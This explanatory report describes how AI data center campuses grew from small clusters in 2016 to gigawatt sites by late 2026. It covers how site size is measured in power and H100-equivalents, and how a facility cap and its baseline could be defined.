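# The growth of AI data center campuses to gigawatt scale and where a size cap could be set

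## What a facility cap is and how the size of an AI site is measured

A facility cap is a legal or treaty limit on the size of a single AI computing site. These sites are AI data centers, which are buildings full of specialized computers that train AI models and run them for users. A campus is a group of these buildings near each other with a common owner or operator. The largest campuses have enough electrical capacity for a city the size of San Diego, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. Anyone drafting a cap needs to know which sites already exist and how large they are. The cap's baseline is the set of sites that exist on a stated date, and which sites it includes depends on what the drafters choose to measure.

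### What a data center contains and what a cap would limit

The basic component is the AI chip, a processor that performs many simple calculations at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, but Google and Amazon design their own, the TPU and Trainium. Each server combines several chips with ordinary processors, memory and network links, and sits in a rack with other servers. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts. That is about ten times as much as a rack in a data center without AI hardware, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans and air conditioners cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to a water loop. Chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release it into the air. Power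 comes from the grid, from gas turbines on the site or from both, usually with diesel generators in reserve.

Developers pack chips together because training a large model is one enormous calculation split among many machines. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* puts the training of a recent leading model at around 10^26 arithmetic operations. Companies spread this work over hundreds of thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging results. Amazon's Trainium2 chips pass data to their neighbors at a terabyte per second, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Short distances make this easier, and each link between separate sites adds a possible point of failure. A single site also needs only one round of permits.

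Epoch AI notes that greater capacity at one site helps developers train more capable models, and this is what gives a limit on sites its point. But a cap would restrict only how much computing an owner can concentrate in one place. It would not restrict how much the owner has in total, and it would affect the size of a training run only indirectly, since a smaller site can do the same work by running longer. At the peak speed of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, 10^26 operations take about 14 hours. A site one tenth as fast would need just under six days. (Real runs reach only part of the peak speed, which lengthens both figures.)

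Owners could also join several sites into one system. Ostrovsky expects companies to connect data centers by fiber-optic cable if training outgrows what one power plant can supply. When Epoch AI launched its data center database in late 2025, it guessed that training at a single site would remain normal for another two years, because sites were growing fast enough to allow it. A binding cap would limit that growth, so the guess might no longer hold.

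### Units of power and units of compute

IT power is the electrical capacity available to a site's computing hardware: servers, network equipment and storage. Engineers state it in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), a gigawatt being 1,000 megawatts. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The ratio between the two at full load is the peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE:

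facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a site. Companies more often publish their average PUE over a period such as a year, which tends to be lower than the peak because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's average for 2025 was 1.09.

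Epoch AI calculates that for a typical Nvidia system, each watt used by the GPUs requires 1.53 watts at the server level, rising to about 1.74 watts of IT power and 2.44 watts of facility power. At full load, only about 41% of the power the site draws reaches the GPUs.

Companies do not consistently say which kind of power they mean. The developer Vantage describes its Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, as 1.4 GW, which is IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists the same campus at about 2 GW, which is facility power in a hot climate. Both figures measure capacity. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so a limit on metered electricity would allow a larger site than a limit of the same number of megawatts on capacity.

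Power measures what a site takes in. Its computing speed is a separate quantity, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). FLOP without the "/s" is a count of operations, such as the 10^26 in a training run. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, so any comparison has to fix the precision, and Epoch AI uses 8-bit numbers because it believes most leading training runs do. It then converts each site's speed into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 3.958 × 10^15 FLOP/s, but only with "sparsity", a feature that NVIDIA says doubles the chip's standard rate on networks with a suitable pattern of zeros. Training rarely uses it, so Epoch AI halves the number:

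H100e = site performance / (1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s)

H100e measures only peak arithmetic speed, so two sites with the same H100e can train a given model at different speeds if their memory or networking differs.

### How Epoch AI estimates the size of a site

Few owners publish complete figures, so outsiders rely heavily on Epoch AI's database. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the first step is to find the site. Staff collect leads from news reports, company announcements, other databases and social media, then look at satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling units with large fans on the roof or along the walls, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation close by. Staff find some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business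 park.

Permits show some details that the pictures don't. Backup diesel generators pollute, so a US operator normally needs an air quality permit for them. The application lists the number and capacity of the generators and sometimes includes plans for buildings not yet begun. Generator capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak power, but it is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than they would need to run at full load.

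The next step is to count cooling units. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat, so the capacity to remove heat indicates how much power the computers can use. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. Then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

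The overhead term accounts for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the staff counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit converts to about 212 MW.

From power the staff move to chips. Where they know only the owner, they assume that the site holds the chips its owner acquired about one quarter earlier, and compute:

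chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Multiplying the number of chips by each chip's FLOP/s gives the site's performance. A compute figure estimated from power carries over any error in the power figure and adds the risk of a wrong guess about the chip. When a company has disclosed its chips, the calculation goes from chips to power instead, and Epoch AI trusts the result more. At Abilene, the builder, Crusoe, disclosed 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips per building. That fits the 103 MW of IT power it reported for each building, which works out to about 2 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of the equipment around it.

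The last estimate is cost, which is IT power multiplied by a flat $38 billion per GW. Of that, $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for buildings, land and utilities. (Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $44 billion per GW of server power, which excludes other IT equipment, and this works out to nearly the same cost.) Because the rate is the same for every site and every kind of chip, the cost estimates are proportional to the power estimates and give no independent check on size.

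Epoch AI's own analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 1,000 MW, that means a range from about 700 to 1,400 MW. The worst mistakes come from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch's staff first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious external cooling, so the model cannot estimate their power.

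The other weakness is incomplete coverage. Epoch AI estimated that on December 3, 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. This matters less for a cap, which concerns the largest sites, because the database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and sites below 100 MW are the hardest to find. The more serious gap is outside the United States, where permits are often unavailable and a large site could more easily go unnoticed.

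### Two sites that change places

On November 30, 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, was the largest tracked site by both IT power (1,246 MW) and compute (1,475,000 H100e). Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, was second by IT power and third by compute, while Abilene was third by IT power and second by compute. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, except for facility power, which is IT power multiplied by the default peak PUE.

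| | New Carlisle | Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner and user | Amazon, Anthropic | Oracle, OpenAI |
| Chips | Amazon Trainium2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| IT power | 1,037 MW | 824 MW |
| Facility power | about 1,240 MW | about 1,150 MW |
| Peak 8-bit performance | 1.62 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 2.02 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
| Compute | 818,000 H100e | 1,019,000 H100e |
| Capital cost | $39.3 billion | $31.2 billion |

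The reversal is due to the sites' different chips. A Trainium2 chip at New Carlisle has about two thirds of an H100's peak speed, while a Blackwell chip at Abilene has about two and a half times the H100's. Each Blackwell chip also draws more power, but the increase in power is smaller than the increase in speed. As a result, New Carlisle uses about 1,270 watts of IT power per H100e and Abilene about 810. The ratio also changes as a site grows. Epoch AI expects Amazon's next 14 buildings at New Carlisle, with newer Trainium3 chips, to add 86% to the site's power and 113% to its compute.

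Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene all exceed 1 GW of facility power. A baseline of sites with at least 1 GW of IT power would have included Colossus 2 and New Carlisle but not Abilene. A threshold of one million H100e would have included Abilene but not New Carlisle.

The 26% gap in IT power between New Carlisle and Abilene is within Epoch AI's usual margin of error, so their ranking is uncertain, though both figures have outside support. Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, representing 618 MW. The research firm Cleanview did its own satellite analysis, and its *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* put New Carlisle above 1 GW in March 2026. Epoch AI estimates 910 MW of IT power for that month, which is consistent with Cleanview's figure if Cleanview means facility power.

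The order by compute is less certain. Oracle gave no date for Abilene's last two buildings, and Epoch AI counts them as running from November 1 because earlier buildings took about seven months to start running from a similar state. Without them, Abilene would have 764,000 H100 equivalents, fewer than New Carlisle.

### Operational, under construction and announced

Press reports often give one number for a site without saying how much of that capacity exists. Operational capacity can draw power now, capacity under construction is physically being built, and announced capacity has only been promised. Vantage, for example, plans 1.4 GW of IT power for the Shackelford County campus. In satellite images from September 4, 2026, Epoch AI saw five roofed buildings there, three of them apparently receiving cooling units and generators. It recorded an operational capacity of zero. In April 2026,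 the seven US sites of Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, had a combined planned capacity of more than 9 GW, but only the Abilene site was running.

Claims about a working site can also exceed its installed capacity. In January 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling at Colossus 2, which had been advertised as a 1 GW site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site's operational IT power at 239 MW that month and 946 MW by mid-June. The site did reach the advertised scale, but a January 2026 baseline taken from the company's claim would have overstated its capacity several times over.

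Even careful observers can misjudge which buildings are running. One version of Epoch AI's April report on Stargate lists Abilene's operating facility power as 0.6 GW, and another lists it as 0.3 GW. The difference comes from two buildings that looked finished from above. Epoch AI now dates their start to late May, partly because Oracle said on April 22 that only 200 MW was in operation.

National totals vary far more. Wood Mackenzie's *US data centre developers prioritise existing project pipelines* counts 331 GW of disclosed US data center capacity of all kinds in early 2026, with 43% under active development. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites the data firm Sightline Climate, which counts only capacity due to open in 2026 and finds 5 GW under construction and up to 11 GW announced with no sign of building work. The research firm SemiAnalysis says Sightline's count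 is wrong "by multiples". Its own *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) puts the capacity under construction in October at 60 GW, with more than 24 GW of it at an advanced stage on just 40 campuses. These totals cover different places and periods, so they are not directly comparable, and none gives the stage of each building at a site, which a baseline would need.

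## The largest AI training clusters from 2016 to 2023

An AI training cluster is a group of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one calculation. Nvidia built one in 2016 with 992 chips that drew about a third of a megawatt. By 2023 the largest known clusters needed 20 to 40 MW, a few percent of what Colossus 2 needs today. OpenAI trained GPT-3 and GPT-4 in these years, and outsiders have estimated the size of the clusters it used. A proposal to cap sites "at GPT-4 level" therefore refers to a real cluster, although its exact size is not public.

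### The largest machines, year by year

The table lists the largest known machines with AI chips and clusters that companies built for AI work. "Est." marks chip counts and power figures that come from outside estimates. All the H100e figures are calculated from 16-bit speeds, because developers mostly trained in 16-bit numbers at the time. On an 8-bit basis, the machines with Nvidia's V100 chip would have about half as many H100e, since the V100 has no faster 8-bit mode.

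| Year | Machine | Owner | AI chips | H100e | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | SaturnV | Nvidia | 992 P100 | – | 0.35 MW in a benchmark |
| 2017 | SaturnV, planned expansion | Nvidia | 5,280 V100 | 670 | – |
| 2018 | Summit | US Department of Energy | 27,648 V100 | 3,492 | 13 MW |
| 2020 | Machine for OpenAI | Microsoft | 10,000, type not stated | 1,270 if V100 | 5 MW (est.) |
| 2021 | OceanLight | Chinese state | 108,000 Sunway (est.) | 6,008 | – |
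| 2022 | GPT-4 cluster | Microsoft | 25,000 A100 (est.) | 7,900 | 24 MW (est.) |
| 2022 | Frontier | US Department of Energy | 38,000 AMD MI250X | 14,566 | 40 MW (est.) |
| 2023 | Eagle | Microsoft | 14,400 H100 | 14,400 | 21 MW (est.) |

SaturnV consisted of 124 servers with eight chips each (Feldman, 2016, *NVIDIA Keeps AI Front and Center at SC16*). It came 28th on the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve linear equations. It drew 349.5 kilowatts, while China's TaihuLight, then the fastest computer in the world, drew 15.4 megawatts (TOP500, 2016). Machines much larger than SaturnV already existed, but their owners had built them for scientific simulation. A year later, NVIDIA (2017) expected an enlarged SaturnV of 660 servers to reach 6.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Announces SaturnV AI Supercomputer Powered by "Volta"* (2017) gives the planned number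 of chips.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the main study of the period, lists Summit as the leading system in both 2019 and 2020. Summit was a scientific machine with a large number of AI chips at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Pilz and colleagues caution that the big machines of 2017 and 2018 mostly did scientific research and may not be comparable to later ones built for large training runs.

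In 2020 Microsoft announced a single system with 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 processor cores, designed specifically to train OpenAI's models. It said the machine would rank among the world's top five supercomputers, but did not disclose the GPU model or the power draw. The GPUs were most likely V100s, because those made up over 90% of the performance that Pilz and colleagues found installed between 2019 and 2021. If so, the machine had about a third of Summit's computing speed and, at Summit's power per chip, needed about 5 MW. GPT-3 may have used only part of it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) assumes that GPT-3 was trained on around 1,000 V100s, or about 130 H100e.

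OceanLight was the first system in the dataset with more than 100,000 chips, though Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether to count them as AI chips, since they serve mainly as ordinary processors. Frontier, also at Oak Ridge, then held the lead through June 2023. Its power is less certain than its chip count. The commonly listed figure is 24.6 MW, while Pilz and colleagues give 40 MW. Because TOP500 reports average power during the benchmark, Pilz and colleagues multiply its figures by 1.5 to estimate the peak, then add cooling and other overhead. The same adjustment would double SaturnV's figure to about 0.7 MW.

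Microsoft's Eagle, which used H100 chips, nearly matched Frontier's computing speed. *Power & grid demand* reproduces Epoch AI's cluster data, which lists Eagle at 21 MW, about half of Frontier's estimated power.

The biggest gap in this record is Google, which uses its TPU chips internally and publishes little about where they are. It could have owned the largest training cluster in some of these years without appearing in the table. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google's TPU v4 of 2021 had 28% of an H100's speed, and estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in late 2023, needed about 35 MW for training. Google reportedly spread the Gemini 1.0 training over several data centers, so this figure doesn't give the size of any one site.

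### How Pilz and colleagues measured the growth

Pilz and colleagues define an AI supercomputer as a system on one contiguous campus that can support the training of large AI models. It must contain suitable chips and, when it first runs, reach at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time, so the threshold rises over time. To find candidates, they ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows. A language model extracted names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, which gave about 2,500 possible systems that the researchers checked by hand. They added entries from TOP500, Epoch AI's list of notable models and Chinese-language searches.

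The resulting dataset has 501 systems from 2019 to 2025, plus 225 older ones. The growth rates come from only the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started running. The table shows the factor by which each quantity grew per year, for all owners and for the leading company-owned systems.

| Growth per year, 2019 to March 2025 | All owners | Companies only |
|---|---|---|
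| Performance (16-bit) | 2.54× | 2.69× |
| Number of chips | 1.60× | 1.82× |
| Performance per chip | 1.60× | 1.50× |
| Power | 1.95× | 2.16× |
| Hardware cost | 1.92× | 2.06× |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× | 1.27× |

Performance is the number of chips times the performance of each, and 1.6 × 1.6 is about 2.56, so more chips and better chips contributed equally to the growth. Among company-owned systems, the main ones a cap would affect, the number of chips accounted for about 60% of the growth (on a logarithmic scale).

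A cap on power would have slowed the growth in chip numbers, but chips would still have become more efficient. With efficiency growing by a factor of 1.34 a year, a site held to a fixed number of megawatts could have more than quadrupled its computing speed in five years by replacing its hardware. A cap in H100e doesn't loosen as chips become more efficient.

These rates describe the top ten, and the record holder grew more slowly. From Summit in January 2019 to xAI's Colossus in March 2025, the leading cluster's performance rose 57-fold, or about 1.9 times a year. Colossus had 7.2 times as many chips as Summit, each about 7.9 times as fast. Summit was unusually powerful for its time, which lowers the growth rate measured from it. The difference between the two rates matters for a cap, because a cap concerns the largest sites. Over five years, growth of 2.5 times a year gives almost a hundredfold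 increase, while 1.9 times a year gives 25-fold. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so the slower rate is a poor guide to current growth.

Pilz and colleagues also estimate that the largest company-owned clusters had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required, assuming that chips reach 40% of their peak speed in practice. A modest cap in those years might therefore have reduced the capacity for experiments and other work without affecting the largest training runs.

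Companies' share of the total performance in the data rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. Performance at the leading public systems still grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, but companies spent far more. In 2019 a regulator could have found many of the largest sites among public laboratories that publish their specifications, but by 2025 most of the capacity belonged to companies with commercial reasons to keep theirs private.

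The study's main weakness is its coverage, which the researchers estimate at 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The dataset includes an estimated 20 to 37% of all H100s, about 12% of A100s and less than 4% of Google's TPUs. By owner, coverage ranges from 43% of Meta's chips to none of Apple's. The researchers found a confirmed or plausible machine for only about half of the 25 largest training runs. The finding that ownership shifted to companies probably still holds, because governments disclose more than companies do, so including the missing systems would make the shift larger. The growth rates are less certain because they are based on a few dozen systems, and a handful of undisclosed Google clusters could change them.

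The power figures are also mostly calculated. Owners reported power for only 15% of the systems, and for the rest Pilz and colleagues used a formula that also works for the GPT-4 cluster. (Epoch AI has since renamed the dataset, and Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* now directs readers to the newer data center database.)

### Converting the GPT-4 cluster

OpenAI has not published how many chips it used to train GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues think it probably used Microsoft's cluster in Iowa. A leak put the number at about 25,000 A100s, and *GPT-4 Tokens*, an unofficial online summary, repeats that figure. According to the summary, the chips ran for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36% of their peak speed and performed 2.15 × 10^25 operations. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) gives the same total and duration but about 20,000 chips. The shared numbers suggest a common origin, so the second source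 adds little confirmation.

The higher count is slightly more plausible. To reach the total, 25,000 chips would have had to run at about 34% of peak speed, which is within the reported range. With 20,000 chips, the figure would be about 42%, more than the 40% that Patel and Nishball describe as achievable in 16-bit training on newer chips in 2024. The conversion below uses 25,000.

For compute, Patel and Nishball's figures imply 3.14 × 10^14 FLOP/s for each A100 and 9.9 × 10^14 for each H100, both at 16 bits:

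25,000 × 3.14 × 10^14 = 7.85 × 10^18 FLOP/s

7.85 × 10^18 / 9.9 × 10^14 = about 7,900 H100e

Comparing the chips at 8 bits gives nearly the same answer, because both are rated twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. A cluster of 20,000 chips would equal about 6,300 H100e.

For power, an A100 draws up to 400 watts, the value used in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025). Pilz and colleagues multiply chip power by 2.03 to cover the rest of the servers, the network and storage. They then multiply by the power usage effectiveness of AI data centers, which they put at 1.17 for 2022, the year OpenAI trained the model:

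25,000 × 400 W = 10 MW for the chips

10 MW × 2.03 = 20.3 MW of IT power

20.3 MW × 1.17 = about 24 MW of facility power

With 20,000 chips, facility power would be about 19 MW. The factor of 2.03 comes from Nvidia's H100 servers, and Pilz and colleagues list applying it to every chip as a limitation. Other models of the same generation needed similar amounts of power. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s at a 27 MW data center, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Gemini 1.0 Ultra needed an estimated 35 MW.

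### What "GPT-4 level" could mean in a cap

A drafter could translate "GPT-4 level" into a cap of about 8,000 H100e or about 20 MW of IT power. Both figures described OpenAI's cluster in 2022, but they are no longer equivalent. At the Abilene site's ratio of about 810 watts per H100e, a cap of 8,000 H100e would allow a 6.4 MW site, while a cap of 20 MW would allow about 25,000 H100e, three times as much computing as OpenAI's cluster had.

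A limit of 8,000 H100e would also allow more training than it appears to. The A100's 8-bit mode handles only whole numbers, so developers trained on it at 16 bits, whereas an H100 can train at 8 bits, which doubles its speed. Comparing A100s at 16 bits with H100s at 8 bits, 25,000 A100s were worth only about 4,000 H100s. *GPT-4 Tokens* estimated in 2023 that about 8,192 H100s could repeat the main training run in 55 days instead of 90 to 100.

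The power limit would have affected computers that have little to do with commercial AI. Tianhe-2, a Chinese scientific supercomputer from 2013, required 24 MW, about the same as the GPT-4 cluster, and Frontier required more. Unless the cap defined AI sites by their chips or their use, it would apply to national laboratories too.

"GPT-4 scale" could instead refer to the training run of about 2 × 10^25 operations, which doesn't determine the size of a site. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 such runs a month. Colossus 2, at 1,475,000 H100e, is now nearly 190 times the size of the GPT-4 cluster. A facility cap at the 2022 level would therefore require the largest existing site to give up more than 99% of its computing capacity, unless it were exempt.

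## From Colossus to the first gigawatt campuses, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024, the largest AI site in Epoch AI's records had 237 MW of IT power. By November 30, 2026, the largest had 1,246 MW, and three American campuses could each draw more than a gigawatt of facility power.

Even the 2024 figure was far above Eagle, Microsoft's 21 MW cluster of 2023. Part of the jump comes from better records of Google's sites. Epoch AI now puts Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, at 79 MW in January 2023, and a Microsoft site that serves OpenAI at 95 MW in June 2023. A site can hold several clusters, so these figures do not show that anyone trained a model on a single cluster that large.

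### How the record moved

The table lists each change in the record for IT power or compute since August 2024, using the latest estimate for each site.

| Date | Site | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 237 | 80,000 | 340 | both |
| September 2, 2024 | Colossus 1 | 139 | 100,000 | 720 | compute |
| February 17, 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 | 200,000 | 720 | both |
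| June 23, 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 | 300,000 | 750 | both |
| October 14, 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 321 | 388,000 | 1,210 | compute |
| December 23, 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 | 471,000 | 750 | both |
| March 23, 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 | 686,000 | 750 | both |
| June 14, 2026 | Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 | compute |
| June 15, 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 | both |
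| October 19, 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 | power |
| November 30, 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 | both |

Most of these dates are estimates from satellite images. By these estimates, Fairwater Atlanta's second record lasted one day, and it may never have happened. The last row gives the date of the estimate, and the site may have reached that capacity earlier. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still ranked Colossus 2 second on November 6, at 946 MW. Some of the additional 300 MW was probably already running before the database included it, though the site could have grown by that much in just over three weeks.

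Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, is missing from the table because Epoch AI revised its compute data. An earlier version had Prometheus taking the record twice, with 490,000 H100e in February 2026 and 760,000 in May. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* now gives 419,000 H100e throughout mid-January to late August, which was never enough to lead. The difference seems to come mainly from the weatherproof tents that Meta uses as data halls. In one group of six tents, five looked structurally complete in May, but an infrared drone video from August 31 showed heat coming from the roof vents of only four. The gas plant next to them was running at about 69% of its capacity. The latest figures for Prometheus, 676 MW and 770,000 H100e on November 30, assume that this plant and a second one were fully running by then, as project documents had forecast.

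The database can also lag behind events. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes, shows Abilene growing from 509,000 to 764,000 H100e on October 28 and to 1,019,000 on November 1. The first increase was for buildings that Oracle had announced as delivered on September 10. A regulator who took the baseline from public data in mid-October would have recorded a third less compute at Abilene than was there. For the largest sites, a cap would need declarations from the owners, and probably inspections, to establish how much compute was present on the baseline date.

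### Why compute has grown faster than power

Since August 2024, the record for compute at a single site has doubled about every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI. The record for power has doubled about every ten months, or grown 2.3 times a year. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5 times a year between 2019 and early 2025. The rates depend somewhat on the method. Using only the first and last rows of the table gives doubling times of 6.6 months for compute and 11.7 months for power.

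Better chips explain the gap between the two rates. In September 2024, Colossus 1 ran on Nvidia's H100 and had about 720 H100e per megawatt of IT power. Colossus 2 uses Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and has about 1,180. A Blackwell chip is two and a half times as fast as an H100 but needs only about 1.5 times the power, including its share of the servers and networking. Colossus 2 therefore gets about 65% more compute from each megawatt than Colossus 1 did two years earlier.

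That is only part of the gap. Between the first and last rows of the table, compute rose 18-fold and power 5.3-fold, so compute per megawatt rose 3.5-fold. More than half of this improvement (on a logarithmic scale) came with the first change of leader, from Google's chips at Papillion to the H100s at Colossus 1. Amazon's Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle still deliver little more compute per megawatt than Colossus 1 did in 2024. The trend in compute therefore depends on which company holds the record as well as on progress in chips, and it could slow for a while if the next leader uses less efficient chips.

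A cap of 1,000 MW of IT power would allow a campus about 720,000 H100e if it used the chips of the original Colossus 1, and about 1.18 million if it used those of Colossus 2.

### How a campus reaches a gigawatt

Epoch AI tracks when construction starts at each campus, when operation begins, and when facility power reaches 1 GW. The table shows these milestones for the five largest sites. Its facility power figures use the default peak PUE for each owner.

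| Site | Land clearing | First chips running | 1 GW of facility power | Months from clearing to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 | March 2026 | 25 |
| Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 29 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | June 2026 | 16 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | October 2025 | not reached | – |
| Prometheus | April 2022 | October 2025 | not reached | – |

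By these figures, New Carlisle became the first gigawatt campus in March 2026. The durations are approximate because permits and high-resolution satellite images appear at irregular intervals.

Construction at New Carlisle followed the usual order. Crews began clearing the northern part of the site in February 2024 and the southern part in June. They then put up a row of similar buildings, seven of which were running 16 months after the first clearing. Once a building has its roof, Epoch AI allows 150 days for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network, or longer if it sees that cooling or power equipment is still missing. In October 2025 the head of AWS said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which is consistent with the first seven buildings being in operation.

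Amazon began using those seven buildings before the rest of the campus was finished. It added four more by December 2025, another five by March 2026 and another two by October, and each of the first 16 has about 57 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* reports that Microsoft brings its buildings into use in pairs, and that each pair added more than 300 MW. Because a campus grows by one building or group of buildings at a time, a regulator could stop it at the last building that fits under a cap without leaving a half-finished structure, as long as the owner knew the cap before starting the next building.

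A lack of available electricity often delays new sites. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports waits of more than five years for power in Virginia and elsewhere on the PJM grid, which serves much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* cites an estimate that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a month's delay at a gigawatt site costs its owner roughly $800 million to $1 billion in revenue. To avoid such losses, several companies have installed gas turbines beside their data centers.

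Turbines can also be late. At the northern end of Prometheus, Meta began clearing land in June 2025 and had roofs on the first five tents by January 2026. In late August 2026, those tents were still not connected to their gas plant. If Epoch AI had applied its 150-day rule without checking the power supply, it would have counted them as running by mid-June.

### Colossus 1 and Colossus 2

Elon Musk's company xAI began both Colossus sites. Musk's SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026 and made it part of SpaceXAI. For Colossus 1, xAI took over a disused appliance factory in Memphis and filled it with 100,000 GPUs in 122 days, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. Utilities had indicated that grid power would take years, so xAI brought in mobile gas generators. The first arrived in June 2024, and the site was running by September.

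Grid power came later. The local utility was delivering 150 MW by May 2025, and Cleanview believes, based on satellite images, that a second substation has since raised this to 300 MW. Aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at the site at the peak, although its original permit covered 15. Twelve remain, totalling about 198 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now lists 340 MW of IT power and 276,000 H100e, from a mix of H100, H200 and B200 chips. Epoch AI's series shows the site falling from 340 MW in July 2025 to 268 MW in September, then returning to 340 MW in November. A cap with a baseline date in early autumn would therefore have fixed the site at about a fifth below its July level.

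Colossus 2 also began with an existing building, of about a million square feet, in southern Memphis. Reusing it saved much of the time that Amazon and Crusoe, the builder at Abilene, spent on new shells. Crews started clearing the land next to the building in February 2025. By early September they had installed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, and the first chips were running in October.

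The chip deliveries are unusually well documented because SpaceX described them in its filing for a stock market listing. The first cluster had about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, and the second had 110,000 of the newer GB300. The next expansion added at least 220,000 more. Epoch AI matches these clusters to October 2025, April 2026 and June 2026, and estimates the site's IT power in those months at 239, 490 and 946 MW. The filing's own power figures are lower, adding up to at least 830 MW by June, apparently because they cover only the GPU servers. Epoch's independent estimates from the site's equipment are close to that total, with enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generation for about 900 MW. Cleanview estimates that the site has roughly 550,000 chips, more than the filing's minimum of 440,000.

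In May 2025 the local utility was studying options for supplying Colossus 2 with between 260 MW and 1.1 GW, but a year later the site still had no utility power. Its electricity came from turbines at a former Duke Energy power station in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval. The company started there with 18 mobile turbines in the summer of 2025, and by mid-May 2026 Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images. Gaffney reports that in July state regulators counted 69 temporary turbines and the plant had a capacity of about 1,775 MW. Colossus 2's present IT power implies a peak demand of about 1,740 MW with cooling and overhead, which is almost all of the plant's capacity.

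### The lawsuit over the turbines

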